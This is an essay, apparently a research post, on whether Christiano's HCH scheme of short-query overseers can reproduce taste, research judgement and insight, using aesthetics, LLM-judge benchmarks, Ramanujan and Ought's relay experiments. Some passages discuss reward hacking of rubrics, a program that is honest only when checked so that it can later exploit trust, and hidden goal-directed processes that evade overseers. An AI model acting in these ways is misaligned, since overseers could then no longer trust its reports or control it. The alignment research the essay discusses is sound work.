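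Other skills can be fitted from examples although nobody can state them as rules. The results range from Goldberg's eleven weights to phrase tables with many millions of entries and networks with billions of parameters. None of this has to be in the lookup table, because copies can keep it behind pointers. But somebody has to collect examples in which experts judge whole cases, and larger results are harder to inspect. A person can read eleven weights and see that one looks odd, but a translation network might fail on some rare sentence without anyone being able to predict it. Christiano used short queries to avoid hidden failures of this kind.

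Over the past fifty years, machine translation has moved from hand-written rules to phrase tables and then neural networks. Each change improved the translations but made the method harder to understand. This history supports Christiano's expectation that a system can regain abilities that its overseers lose. It is less encouraging for an explicit core, because the regained ability is in a form that the overseers can use but not understand.

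Some skills may have neither a known rule nor enough examples. A restorer of old violins may see a particular kind of damage only once in a career. A scientist chooses a major research problem perhaps a few dozen times, and often learns only years later whether the choice was good. Copies could still show such people the whole case and ask for advice. If the experts were unavailable, the copies would have too few past decisions to fit even eleven weights reliably.

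## Judging taste from short answers

People who can't explain a preference can usually say which of two things they prefer. An editor can pick the better of two stories in one word, and a scientist can do the same with two projects. Researchers therefore often collect judgements of taste as comparisons, each of which carries only one bit. In 2017 Christiano and other researchers used about 900 such answers, from a person comparing pairs of short videos, to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

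A question with a short answer can still be long. "Which of these two paintings is better?" takes one bit to answer, but the person answering has to see both paintings. Two photographs of 100 by 100 pixels in sixteen shades contain 80,000 bits, 800 times as much as the largest query Christiano considered. With pointers, "Is [a] better than [b]?" fits into a query, but the overseer who receives it still can't see either painting whole. Learning from comparisons therefore meets the low-bandwidth limit only if copies can split the comparison into smaller questions.

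### From comparisons to a scale

The usual way to turn comparisons into a scale is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each work has a strength s, and the chance that a judge prefers A to B is

P(A beats B) = s_A / (s_A + s_B).

Suppose judges prefer painting A to painting B in three comparisons out of four, and B to C in two out of three. The formula then gives A three times the strength of B, and B twice the strength of C, so their strengths could be 6, 2 and 1. It predicts that A would beat C in 6/7, or 86%, of comparisons, although nobody has compared them. With many works, the results rarely fit any set of strengths exactly, so a program searches for the strengths that make the results most likely.

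A judge can sort 1,000 works with about 10,000 comparisons, far fewer than the 499,500 possible pairs. The judge places the works one at a time, comparing each new one with the middle of the sorted list, then with the middle of the remaining half, and so on. Ten comparisons are enough to place each work, because 2^10 is 1,024. At thirty seconds per comparison, one person could finish in about 83 hours. Judges sometimes contradict themselves, so they would need to compare close pairs several times.

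A lookup table could store the finished list, and copies could compare two works by their positions in it. But a new work has no position. The list also leaves out much of what a critic knows. It doesn't record why A beat B, so it can't help someone improve B. It also uses the same order for every setting, although the better painting for a gallery may be worse for a hospital waiting room.

The formula also hides disagreement between judges. Suppose one judge ranks three paintings A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three judges prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The formula gives all three paintings the same strength, just as it would if the judges had no preferences. A user who shares the first judge's taste would learn nothing from this scale.

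### Why features may not add up

To judge a new painting, copies would have to start from things they can check, such as pale colours or curved lines, and work up to a verdict. In *Aesthetic Concepts* (1959), the philosopher Frank Sibley argued that no list of such features is ever enough to establish that something is "delicate", "graceful" or "balanced", words that people need taste to apply. Anyone with normal eyesight can see that a vase is pale pink and slightly curved, but some will miss that it is delicate. Sibley accepted that the vase is delicate because of its colour and shape, but denied that any description of them, however full, could oblige someone to agree that it is delicate.

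In matters of taste, the same feature can count either way. Regular metre and rhyme make one poem powerful and another monotonous. Pale colours and gentle contrasts are as typical of insipid things as of delicate ones. Being good at chess, by contrast, can only count in favour of calling someone intelligent, and a person with enough abilities of this kind is undeniably intelligent.

Sibley accepts that rules can show that a description doesn't fit. In his example, a painting in the next room consists only of one or two bars of very pale blue and grey on a pale fawn background. You can be sure without looking that it isn't garish, but you can't tell whether it is serene or insipid. Low-bandwidth overseers are always in this position. Sibley also imagines someone without taste who works out rules from careful observation and often says the right thing. He thinks this person is only guessing,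 and that a slight change in the object could make the guess wrong.

In *Why Aesthetic Value Judgements Cannot Be Justified*, Kulka discusses one of the philosopher Eddy Zemach's objections, that a musical score contains enough information to judge the piece even though it uses no aesthetic words. In the same way, Zemach argues, a list of the colour at every point of a painting must settle whether the painting is balanced. Kulka agrees, but replies that such a list applies only to that painting, so nobody could use it as a rule for judging others.

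Zemach also argues that a partial description supports a reasonable guess, which gets less certain as more details are missing. Kulka replies that changing the line between the *Mona Lisa*'s lips would ruin her smile, although more than 99% of the painting would stay the same. An almost complete description can therefore leave out the most important detail.

Pointers help with part of this problem by giving the group access to the complete list of colours. A copy that looked at 24 random pixels would miss a change to 1% of a picture about 79% of the time, but a group that examined every part could find it. People's brains also start from the light that reaches their eyes, so some procedure leads from that light to the judgement that a vase is delicate. Sibley denies that the difficulty is just extreme complexity, but his examples are much stronger evidence against short rules that people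 can state than against every possible procedure. His point that a rule-follower doesn't see the delicacy matters less here, because the copies only need to give the right answer.

Kulka defends a narrower version of Sibley's view. He thinks rules can establish that a building is Gothic, that a play is tragic, and often that a work is bad, but never that it is good. He gives examples of three paintings that are well balanced but, as far as he can tell, have nothing else in common: a crowded Venetian scene by Bellini, a portrait by Jawlensky and a still life by Braque. If he is right, a table should be better at rejecting poor work than at recognising the best.

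### Asking good critics

In 1757 David Hume looked for a standard of taste in critics more than in rules. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics*, he thought that judgements of beauty express feelings and so can't strictly be true or false, but that some are still absurd, such as ranking the minor poet John Ogilby above Milton. His standard is the joint verdict of critics who have good sense and delicate feeling, are practised, have compared many works and are free from prejudice. Such critics are rare, so the verdict has to build up over time and across cultures.

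Hume illustrates delicate feeling with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste a wine, and one notices a hint of leather while the other notices iron. Everyone laughs at them until the barrel is emptied and a key on a leather strap is found at the bottom. Each man's report is one word long, and people without his palate can check it. This is encouraging for a system that works with short messages, but each man had to taste the wine to make his report.

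Some philosophers object that Hume's account is circular because it defines good art by the approval of good critics, and good critics by their approval of good art. Windsor (2023), in *Not Circular*, replies that Hume has a way of identifying good art that doesn't depend on these critics. Others say the five qualities already break the circle, but someone must still judge whether a critic's feeling is delicate enough, which itself seems to require taste. Copies looking for an expert to consult would have the same problem. They could count the exhibitions a critic has reviewed or check whether the critic is a friend of the artist, but they couldn't determine delicacy from such records.

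Hume also accepts that good critics may disagree without being at fault, because they differ in temperament or come from different cultures. *The Chief Business of the True Judges in Hume’s Standard of Taste* (2024) goes further and argues that their joint verdict is the standard because it includes these differences. On this reading, a single Bradley–Terry scale would lose part of the standard. The copies would need several scales and a way to tell which one suits the user.

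### Giving reasons for liking a jam

A person who splits a judgement into parts may also judge less well. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, had 49 students taste and rate five strawberry jams that experts had already ranked. Before rating them, some students wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, and the others wrote about an unrelated choice. According to the MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, the students' ratings had a correlation with the experts' ratings of 0.11 for those who gave reasons and 0.55 for those who didn't.

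In another experiment by Wilson and Schooler, 243 students chose university courses. Some gave reasons, and others rated every piece of information about every course. Both groups agreed less with expert opinion than students who did neither. Thorsteinson and Withrow (2009), in *Does unconscious thought outperform conscious thought on complex decisions?*, point out that rating everything did more harm than giving reasons. This counts against decomposition, because rating everything is the more thorough way of splitting up a choice. Wilson and Schooler think that giving reasons drew attention to the wrong criteria, while rating many details made the courses look more alike.

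Most students in the jam experiment tasted all five jams before they wrote any reasons, so they may have forgotten or confused the tastes. The MIT Press Reader mentions a footnote about five participants who wrote their reasons straight after each jam and agreed more closely with the experts, but five people are too few to settle the matter.

Studies of other choices have had mixed results. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) let people choose a poster to keep, and those who had first given reasons were less satisfied with their posters three weeks later. *When does explicit justification impair decision making?* (McMackin and Slovic, 2000) found that reasoning made people worse at an intuitive task and better at an analytic one. Thorsteinson and Withrow asked 153 students to rate four apartments, and spending four minutes listing reasons made no significant difference. However, the best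 apartment was the one with nine good points and three bad ones, so choosing it took little taste.

The students who gave reasons apparently lost touch with a good preference they already had, whereas copies who see only fragments have no such preference. They would know a few attributes but have no feeling for how much each one matters, so they would have to get the weights elsewhere, perhaps by fitting a formula to experts' ratings, as Goldberg did with psychologists.

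### Replacing taste with a checklist

Software can now test whether a list of short questions reproduces a person's taste. *Modeling Collaborator* (Toubal, Avinash and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that sorts photographs by concepts such as "gourmet tuna", as one person understands them. A language model turns the person's description of the concept into questions. For each photograph, a vision model answers the questions, usually with yes or no, and a vision model also writes a caption. The language model then uses the answers and caption to decide whether the photograph fits the concept.

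The researchers compared this with asking the vision model one direct question, such as "Is this an image of gourmet tuna?" The scores below combine the share of accepted pictures that belong to the concept with the share of pictures belonging to the concept that each method accepted. A perfect score is 1.

| Concept | One direct question | Questions about parts, with a caption |
|---|---|---|
| Gourmet tuna | 0.67 | 0.67 |
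| Healthy dish | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Real stop sign, not a picture of one | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Average of seven hard concepts | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Average of seven easy concepts | 0.80 | 0.82 |

Splitting the question helped a little on average but not with gourmet tuna, the clearest case of taste. The system had six strategies and used 100 labelled pictures to choose the best one for each concept. For gourmet tuna, the system's detailed scores were identical to the direct question's, so the chosen strategy may have been little more than the direct question.

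The judgement didn't depend on the parts alone. One of the questions about tuna was "Is the dish gourmet?", which left the judgement of taste to the vision model. That model received the whole photograph with each question, and the language model also received a caption describing it.

Toubal and colleagues also compared the system with people. They trained small classifiers on labels from each source and tested how well the classifiers agreed with the person who had defined the concept. On the hard concepts, classifiers trained on the system's labels scored 0.60 on average, the same as those trained on about 600 labels from that person. Paid strangers, given a description and examples, labelled about 3,000 pictures per concept, and classifiers trained on their labels scored 0.54. Given a written description, the system therefore applied someone's idea of a healthy dish at least as well as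 other people did.

Checklists do better when a task has clearer requirements. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) tested language models as judges of written reports. With six checks that a person had written, the judge passed 95.8% of correct reports when it answered the checks one by one and 97.9% when it read them as a single paragraph, and it caught every flawed report both ways. Splitting the standard into yes-or-no questions therefore lowered accuracy only slightly. But with a checklist that a model had generated, the judge passed at most 4.2% of correct reports, whichever model was judging. Most of the skill was in deciding what to check, and that skill would have to come from the table of answers or from somewhere else.

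*Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories* (2026) reports a similar pattern for the work of AI agents. Checklists written for each task matched people's preferences 73.0% of the time, compared with 61.3% for a judge that gave an overall impression and 56.9% for a generic checklist. People agreed only moderately with each other about how much progress an agent had made (0.466, where 1 is perfect agreement). They agreed completely about individual checks, but only 12 checks had ratings from two people.

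A checklist that measures quality well may stop doing so once a model is trained to satisfy it. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examined a model trained with rewards for meeting a list of criteria. About 90% of the reward was for including particular content, and most of the rest was for avoiding errors. Judges who used the criteria preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's in 373 of 432 comparisons. Judges who didn't use the criteria rated the trained model higher for completeness but lower for everything else, including overall quality. Distillation could exploit a table in the same way if the table's questions covered only the parts of good work that are easy to name.

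### Trained judges of stories

Judges that learn directly from comparisons don't need a checklist. A network gives each story a score, and the Bradley–Terry formula turns the difference between two scores into a prediction of which story people will prefer. Training adjusts the network until its predictions match people's choices. The network can then score stories that nobody has compared.

*LitBench* (2025) tested such judges on creative writing. The best one, with 8 billion parameters, chose the same story as people 78% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Judges that could also write out their reasoning did almost as well without it, but their agreement fell to 72% when they used it, which resembles what happened with the jams. Written reasoning worked better in *UniCreative* (2026), where a judge that critiques both texts before choosing reached 80.7%, compared with 73.1% for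 Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a general model from 2025. Writing out reasons can evidently help a judge that has learned from examples which reasons matter.

These percentages depend on which comparisons the researchers keep. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) tested 21 models on pairs of texts that differ in creativity, style and emotional effect but not in grammar, accuracy or length. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) reports that the correct answers came from eleven professional evaluators, who had trained for eight hours on a shared scoring guide. A pair entered the test only if at least two of three evaluators preferred the same text and the scores differed by at least one point on a scale from 0 to 3. This filter makes the answers more reliable, but it removes many of the cases where Hume's good critics would disagree.

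Each of these judges reads two whole texts, rather than small parts of them, and outputs one bit. The best judge in *LitBench* is also too large to fit in a table with 10^8 rows. Copies could consult it as they would an outside translator, but they would then be using its good taste without knowing what good taste consists of.

### Predicting which research will succeed

Taste in research is easier to test in one respect, because experiments eventually show which of two methods worked better. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) collected pairs of competing ideas from conference papers and tested whether a system could predict which would score higher on a set of standard tests. The system combined a version of GPT-4.1, trained on 6,000 pairs, with a program that finds related papers. On ideas about language processing, it was right 64.4% of the time, while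 25 human experts were right 48.9% of the time, about the same as guessing. The system also scored 63.6% on unpublished ideas, so it wasn't just remembering published results.

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) found that specially trained models with 8 billion parameters could beat the leading general models at predicting the success of research ideas by comparing them. With further training, they could also give coherent explanations for their choices. But a coherent explanation may not describe how the model actually chose, so copies of the model might not reach the same verdict from the stated reasons.

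The experts scored low at predicting which method would work, so a table may not lose much by lacking their intuition, at least for this task. But the judge still needs to read both ideas, and two 200-word descriptions would contain about 2,200 bits even at one bit per letter, 22 times as much as Christiano's largest query. The task also takes the research goal as given, while scientists have to decide which goals are worth pursuing.

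*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) comes closer to that decision by using citations as a sign of lasting influence. The researchers trained a judge to predict which ideas would attract more citations. The judge also worked on papers from later years and from fields outside its training data. Its advantage remained when they compared papers with similar authors, institutions, dates and topics, so it wasn't just favouring famous laboratories. Citations still partly measure fashion, and an important result in a small field may attract few.

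Choosing between two ideas is also easier than proposing a good one. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 proposals by AI agents with the papers that human researchers later published in 2026. The agents, which used six recent models, fell well short of human communities at picking the directions that the field later took. An excellent idea that no human pursued would count against them, so the test measures agreement with researchers more than the value of the ideas. Giving the agents more background about the field mainly changed how varied their proposals were and did little to bring them closer to human research. Even with groups of agents up to 17 times larger, performance levelled off well below the human level.

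## Inventing concepts and having insights

A judge can compare two research ideas only after somebody has thought of them. Srinivasa Ramanujan, an Indian mathematician who died in 1920 at 32, is a well-known example of someone whose ideas seemed to come from nowhere. He filled notebooks with results, mostly without proofs, and credited his family's goddess with inspiring them.

In *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* (2019), Alex Zhu uses Ramanujan to challenge Christiano's proposal. Zhu accepts that explicit steps are enough to verify Ramanujan's results. According to Bhavana's *Fifty Golden Years with Ramanujan*, the mathematician Bruce Berndt counted 3,254 theorems in the notebooks and has published five volumes that set out to prove them. But Zhu sees no reason why explicit steps should reproduce the intuition Ramanujan used to find the results.

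### A street in Louvain

Zhu's main example is a puzzle from the *Strand Magazine* of December 1914. A man in Louvain, Belgium, lives on a street with more than 50 and fewer than 500 houses, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The numbers on one side of his house add up to the same total as the numbers on the other side.

Ramanujan's friend P. C. Mahalanobis found the answer in a few minutes by trial and error, then read the puzzle to Ramanujan, who was cooking. Ramanujan dictated a continued fraction that gave the solutions for streets of any length. He told Mahalanobis that the solution was obviously a continued fraction, so he had asked himself which one, "and the answer came to my mind". IMSc, a mathematics institute in Chennai, reproduces Mahalanobis's recollection.

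Bhavana's *Timeless Geniuses, Celestial Clocks and Continued Fractions* works the puzzle out. If the street has m houses and the man lives at number n, then

1 + 2 + … + (n − 1) = (n + 1) + … + m.

Adding up both sides and rearranging gives

(2m + 1)² − 2(2n)² = 1.

With x for 2m + 1 and y for 2n, this becomes x² − 2y² = 1, a case of what mathematicians call Pell's equation. When x and y are large, the 1 hardly matters, so x² is almost twice y² and x/y is very close to √2. The solutions are therefore unusually good fractions for √2, and a continued fraction produces exactly such fractions:

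√2 = 1 + 1/(2 + 1/(2 + 1/(2 + …))).

Cutting this off after each step gives 1, 3/2, 7/5, 17/12, 41/29 and so on. Every second fraction, starting with 3/2, solves the puzzle's equation:

| Fraction x/y | Houses in the street (m) | The man's house (n) |
|---|---|---|
| 3/2 | 1 | 1 |
| 17/12 | 8 | 6 |
| 99/70 | 49 | 35 |
| 577/408 | 288 | 204 |
| 3363/2378 | 1,681 | 1,189 |

Only the street with 288 houses is the right length, so the man lives at number 204. The house numbers on each side of his add up to 20,706.

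In *On Ramanujan, continued fractions and an interesting street number*, the mathematician John Butcher guesses that Ramanujan was thinking of a slightly different fraction, 3 − 1/(6 − 1/(6 − …)). It gives 3/1, 17/6, 99/35 and 577/204, whose denominators are the house numbers. Each house number is six times the previous one, minus the one before that.

A commenter on *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* thinks the story makes Ramanujan's insight sound more mysterious than it was. In the commenter's view, an experienced mathematician could spot Pell's equation within a minute, and the link from there to continued fractions is standard. Ramanujan had worked on continued fractions for years, and Quanta Magazine (2016) credits his mastery of them for some of his deep results. Continued fractions can reveal patterns that decimals hide. The golden ratio's decimals, 1.6180339887…, have no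 apparent pattern, but every number in its continued fraction is 1.

The commenter also cites Berndt's view that Ramanujan worked out every step. G. H. Hardy, the Cambridge mathematician who brought Ramanujan to England, once told him about a taxi with the dull number 1729. Ramanujan replied that it was the smallest number that is the sum of two cubes in two different ways (1³ + 12³ and 9³ + 10³). He had written this in a notebook before he came to Cambridge.

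If the commenter is right, some of Ramanujan's insights were quick recall of things he had once worked out slowly, which is what distillation is supposed to provide. But Zhu's question also applies to every other mathematician's intuition, including that of whoever first connected Pell's equation with continued fractions.

### Knowing whatever another computation knows

Zhu's question matters because Christiano wants HCH to meet a standard he calls ascription universality. HCH meets this standard if it is better informed than any other computation that isn't too large. One such computation might be a theorem-proving program that reasons as Ramanujan did.

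A program like this may never state its beliefs, so an observer has to ascribe them. For example, an observer could use a chess program's moves to infer what it "believes" about the rules. HCH's own beliefs are the answers it gives to questions. HCH has to be better informed than the program under every reasonable way of ascribing beliefs to the program.

Suppose that HCH estimates some quantity X as h, while the beliefs ascribed to the program put it at p. HCH dominates the program if a judge who knows both estimates would always go with HCH's:

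expected value of X, given h and p = h.

If the program assigns a conjecture a probability of 95% and HCH assigns it 50%, a judge who knows the program's excellent record might prefer 95%. HCH would then fail the test, because the program's estimate reflects something that HCH hasn't taken into account. Christiano also wants a limit on the computation this takes: if HCH could simulate the program with a budget of N, a budget of kN should be enough to dominate it, where k is a fairly small number.

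An overseer that met this standard would be hard to trick, since it would know everything the system it supervises knows. But overseers who see only short queries can't meet it as it stands, because the judge's own knowledge counts too. A judge who speaks French won't defer to a system that has lost its French. Christiano suggests judging such a system from the viewpoint of someone who lacks the same knowledge. He thinks you should be fairly reassured to learn that, if you knew little chemistry, you would expect an AI to turn out well. He considers the need for such an odd argument a flaw in his definition, and hopes for a better one.

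### Trusting an intuition because it works

In response to the worry about intuition, Christiano says that HCH can use an intuition simply because it works. Copies can ask, "Has [program] usually been right about statements like [s]?" and trust the program if the answer is yes.

Ramanujan made the same argument for himself in a letter to Hardy in February 1913. Hardy quotes the letter in his obituary, *Srinivasa Ramanujan* (1921). Ramanujan wrote that under his theory 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + … equals −1/12, and that he expected Hardy to direct him to the lunatic asylum for saying so. He asked Hardy to verify his results and, if they were correct, to grant "that there may be some truths in my fundamental basis".

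The strange sum has a precise meaning. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann had studied a function that equals 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + … wherever that sum settles on a value. The function can be extended to s = −1, where it equals −1/12. But Hardy found that Ramanujan's work in India on prime numbers was "definitely wrong", and that many of the results were false as well as badly proved.

Ramanujan wrongly thought that primes one less than a multiple of four, such as 3, 7 and 11, would outnumber primes one more than a multiple of four, such as 5, 13 and 17, by a margin that grows without limit. The first kind is ahead or level in every count up to 26,860. The second kind takes the lead at 26,861, and J. E. Littlewood proved in 1914 that the lead switches between them infinitely often.

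Christiano accepts that a track record isn't always enough to justify trusting an intuition. If the intuition also reflects facts that nobody can confirm from that record, HCH has to do more. Suppose copies have three explanations for a program's success: it guesses at random, it always tells the truth, or it tells the truth only when somebody can check. After 20 confirmed statements, random guessing is a poor explanation, because it would do this well only about once in a million attempts. The other two explanations fit the record equally well. If the copies first thought general honesty was 99 times as likely as selective honesty, they will still think so after 20 million confirmed statements.

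This is often acceptable, because general honesty is the more plausible starting assumption for most programs. Christiano thinks the hard case is a program with aims of its own, which tells the truth to gain trust that it will later exploit. HCH can't detect this from the program's record, so it has to know what is happening inside the program.

Dai guesses that HCH would have to take the program apart, work out why it succeeds, and then reason in the same way. This may take far more computation than running the program. If the program takes a billion steps, Christiano's standard might allow ten billion steps for understanding it. If the computation needed to understand it grows with the square of the program's size, HCH would need 10^18 steps. For instance, a theorem prover might rely on a rough way of judging how likely unproved statements are to be true. HCH might need a good theory of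 such judgements before it could understand the prover.

Another commenter suggested a weaker rule, under which HCH treats any computation it can't understand within its budget as a problem. That would be safer, but it might rule out intuitions like Ramanujan's. In March 2019 Dai further concluded that an overseer who understands everything in a network while training it is in effect programming it by hand, in small steps. Dai doubted that such slow programming could compete with ordinary machine learning. Christiano's permission to use what works helps here, but only for the parts of an intuition that raise no extra obligation.

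### Searching for the idea

Copies could also replace insight with a search. In the discussion of *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, Christiano suggests generating possible solutions, perhaps by sampling what a person might propose, and giving each one to an evaluator. For the Louvain puzzle, copies could try all 449 permitted street lengths and check whether m(m + 1)/2 is a square number. Only 288 works, because 288 × 289 / 2 = 41,616 = 204².

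This finds the house but misses Ramanujan's general solution. To find that, copies could search through continued fractions that start with one number and then repeat another. If both numbers are between 1 and 10, there are 100 candidates, and only the fraction for √2 keeps producing solutions. The search is so small because somebody already had the idea of looking at continued fractions.

*The Ramanujan Machine* (2019) carries out a much larger search of this kind. Its programs compare the values of many continued fractions with expressions that contain constants such as e and π, and report matches as conjectures for people to prove. One of them is

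e/(e − 2) = 4 − 1/(5 − 2/(6 − 3/(7 − …))).

Part of the method is a lookup table. A program stores the values of one side of the equation to a limited number of digits, looks up each value of the other side, and recalculates any matches more precisely. If it compared 10^12 pairs to ten digits, it might find around a hundred coincidental matches, and checking a few more digits would eliminate nearly all of them. So a mechanical search can make discoveries in the area of mathematics Ramanujan worked in, provided that people first choose the form of the answer.

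A commenter objected that many copies searching at once need a way to divide up the possibilities. Christiano answered that they can choose at random. This isn't very wasteful, since finding a particular solution at random takes about twice as many attempts on average as going through the list in order.

Christiano is more concerned about security. Suppose one proposal in 10^12 is brilliant, while one in 10^9 is bad but fools the evaluator. A search long enough to find a brilliant proposal will also find about a thousand bad ones that pass. The evaluator therefore has to be much more reliable than it would for ordinary proposals. Christiano notes that the evaluator can use far more copies than the search does, but this helps only if evaluation can be split into short queries that remain secure. Checking a mathematical proof can be split this way. Evaluating a plan for a new laboratory may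 be harder to split, because it requires judging people, money and scientific promise.

A related risk is that a search for theories could produce a long calculation that predicts well but that nobody understands, with a process hidden inside it that has its own aims. Christiano hopes that copies could detect such a process by looking for harmful reasoning within the calculation, which should require only easier searches than those the process itself carries out.

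He doesn't expect anyone to run these enormous searches in full, because distillation is supposed to make them fast. But the distilled network has to learn which ideas a search would have found. If it succeeds, it has something like Ramanujan's intuition, and overseers still need a way to know when to trust that intuition.

### Keeping a whole problem in mind

A commenter in the same discussion objected that creative work needs a "wide" state of mind. Someone searching for a solution remembers where the search stands, which approaches failed, and why each one looked promising. If nobody can compress this knowledge, a scientist with a week may do no better than one with ten minutes, because each successor could spend the whole week catching up. Ought later had a series of people work on programming puzzles, each working briefly before the next took over.

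Some searches do have a compact state. The simplex algorithm finds the best plan under fixed limits, such as the most profitable mix of cakes from a given amount of flour and sugar. Its whole state is one grid of numbers, so a worker can carry out one step and hand over the grid. The commenter expects important scientific problems to be different, because what someone learns on one branch of a search often changes how they should explore another. For example, a Go program could get better at judging positions while it considers its moves, and apply that improvement on every branch. Copies in a simple tree report only to whoever asked them, so these lessons wouldn't spread to other branches.

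Christiano replies that the links between branches aren't necessary, because a copy that needs the result of another branch can run that branch again. This works in principle but can be extremely slow. Suppose there are 20 branches and each one uses the results of all the earlier ones. The second branch then takes two runs, the third takes four, and the twentieth takes 2^19, or 524,288. If copies store each result behind a pointer, all the branches together take only 20 runs.

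Storage helps a copy that knows what to look for, but in creative work people often connect two things without having looked for a connection. A million stored notes form about 500 billion pairs, so copies can't examine them all closely. They could file the notes by subject. A copy working on x² − 2y² = 1 could then find continued fractions in any good index of mathematics, but the first person to see that connection had no such entry to look up.

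Christiano's general answer is again to divide the knowledge among many copies, though he says it's an open question whether this works. He asks for examples of understanding that can't be divided this way, and says he can imagine some in problems that require unusual creativity or concepts that people have to handle intuitively.

### Calculus before it had rules

Christiano's view that copies can divide up anything people can state formally is plainly right about calculus in its modern form. The derivative of a formula gives the slope of its curve, and a few rows can find the derivative of anything built from x by addition and multiplication:

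| Query | Fixed response |
|---|---|
| "Differentiate a plain number" | 0 |
| "Differentiate x" | 1 |
| "Differentiate [A] + [B]" | (derivative of [A]) + (derivative of [B]) |
| "Differentiate [A] × [B]" | (derivative of [A]) × [B] + [A] × (derivative of [B]) |

For x × x, the last row gives 1 × x + x × 1, or 2x. The same four rows work on a formula a thousand pages long, and each copy can apply them without the concept of a slope.

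Mathematicians used calculus for well over a century before they put it on a sound formal basis. To find the slope of x², they increased x by a tiny amount o, which increases x² by 2xo + o². They divided this by o to get 2x + o, then dropped the o to get 2x. In 1734 the philosopher George Berkeley objected that o can't be zero, because they had divided by it, and must be zero, because they had dropped it. Mathematicians removed the contradiction only in the nineteenth century, by defining the slope as the value that 2x + o approaches as o shrinks toward zero.

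An evaluator that accepted only valid formal steps would have rejected calculus in 1734. One that judged by results would have kept calculus, because its answers were right, but would also have accepted Ramanujan's mistakes about primes for a long time. Copies would need a way to decide which contradictions to tolerate for now, and their formal rules can't provide one.

Some of the early work looks suitable for short queries. In November 1675 Gottfried Leibniz, one of the inventors of calculus, wondered whether the derivative of a product is the product of the derivatives. This would make the derivative of x × x equal to 1, so he rejected it and looked for another rule. Copies could easily propose and test a short rule like this. But Leibniz already had the idea of a derivative and a notation for writing down possible rules.

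### How copies might form a concept

The Louvain puzzle can also show how copies might arrive at a concept that isn't in their table. Suppose that they know arithmetic but have never heard of Pell's equation:

| Stage | Query | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Collect | "Which houses work in streets of up to 1,000?" | The list 1, 6, 35, 204, stored as [A] |
| Propose | "Could each number in [A] depend on the two before it?" | Try a × (last) + b × (the one before) |
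| Fit | "Which a and b fit [A]?" | a = 6 and b = −1 |
| Test | "What does this predict next?" | 1,189, which a longer search confirms |
| Store | "Keep this rule for later" | The rule, stored as [R] with a note on where it worked |
| Reuse | "Does [R] fit 3, 17, 99, 577?" | Yes |

The copies now have a name for something they couldn't refer to before. "Does [R] fit [list]?" is a short query, even though writing out what [R] means might take a page. The copies can also use [R] in further rules, so concepts can build on one another while each query stays short.

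DreamCoder, a program that Kevin Ellis and colleagues described in 2021, gives some evidence that a program can build new concepts from a fixed set of commands. It solves small programming problems by search, looks for pieces that several solutions share, and stores each useful piece as a new command. When it learned to sort lists, it first built commands for simpler jobs, such as finding the largest number, and then combined them. Ellis and colleagues estimated that a brute-force search for the same solution, using only the original commands, would take more than 10^72 years. But people chose the practice problems, and a neural network guided the search, taking each whole problem as input.

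The doubtful stage is "Propose". The copies looked for a rule based on the last two numbers because somebody had put that kind of rule on their list of things to try. If it hadn't been on the list, they would have needed a way to think of a new kind of rule.

AM, a program Lenat wrote in 1976, before Cyc, got further with general rules than one might expect. It started with roughly 100 ideas about sets and 250 rules of thumb. One rule was to look at extreme cases of anything it could measure. After AM had learned to count a number's divisors, this rule led it to the primes, which have only two, and to numbers with more divisors than any smaller number, such as 12, 24 and 36. Lenat later learned that Ramanujan had also studied this second kind. A query like "Which [a] has the most [b]?" would easily express such a rule.

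Lenat thought that AM ran out of discoveries because its rules of thumb suited the sets it had started with but not the new concepts, so it needed new rules of thumb. He and John Seely Brown also concluded in 1984 that AM's discoveries had depended partly on its programming language. Mathematical ideas were so short in that language that small random changes often produced another meaningful idea. In most other subjects, the same changes would produce nonsense.

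Nobody has shown that copies who see only a few words at a time can invent a new kind of concept when neither their table nor their library suggests where to look. Christiano's search could eventually reach any concept that has a short description in terms the copies already use. But a concept like the derivative needs several new ideas before it becomes useful, and a search that keeps only what passes a test may throw the first ones away. Hardy saw value in such unfinished work. He thought Ramanujan's failure with the primes was perhaps more wonderful than any of his successes, because Ramanujan had thought of these problems by himself, without the methods that European mathematicians were using on them.

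## Trials of programming and research in short pieces

In 2018 Christiano expected that within a year or two there would be good demonstrations that people could split hard problems into tiny pieces. From September to November of that year, Ought tried something similar with programmers. Each worked on a puzzle for ten minutes and then handed the shared notes and code to someone who had seen none of the earlier work.

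### Ten minutes per programmer

The puzzles came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems that take both an insight and a working program to solve. One of the easier ones is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. The website checks answers automatically, and a relay ended when a player found the right one. Ought estimated that one of its players working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle.

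The 103 programmers who volunteered started 40 puzzles and solved four in 48 hours of work. The work took 288 turns and averaged 72 minutes per puzzle started, which is within the range Ought expected for one person. Even at 90 minutes per puzzle, people working alone would have solved 32 in the same time.

Ought concluded only that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient for puzzles like these. It had spread the players thinly, so only 25 of the puzzles had more than five players, and many relays stopped long before an hour was up. Nobody solved the same puzzles alone under controlled conditions. The players were also new to the format and might have learned better ways to split up the work.

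The longest relay had 41 players and lasted almost seven hours. They had to count the numbers that contain all ten digits and whose neighbouring digits always differ by one. Their program kept ten yes-or-no flags to record which digits a number contained, but one line marked the number's first digit as missing. The program would have missed 9,876,543,210, the smallest number that qualifies, because its only 9 is at the front. The bug was still there when the last player finished. Ought thinks it probably contributed to the failure, since nobody had enough time in ten minutes to understand the program and find the faulty line.

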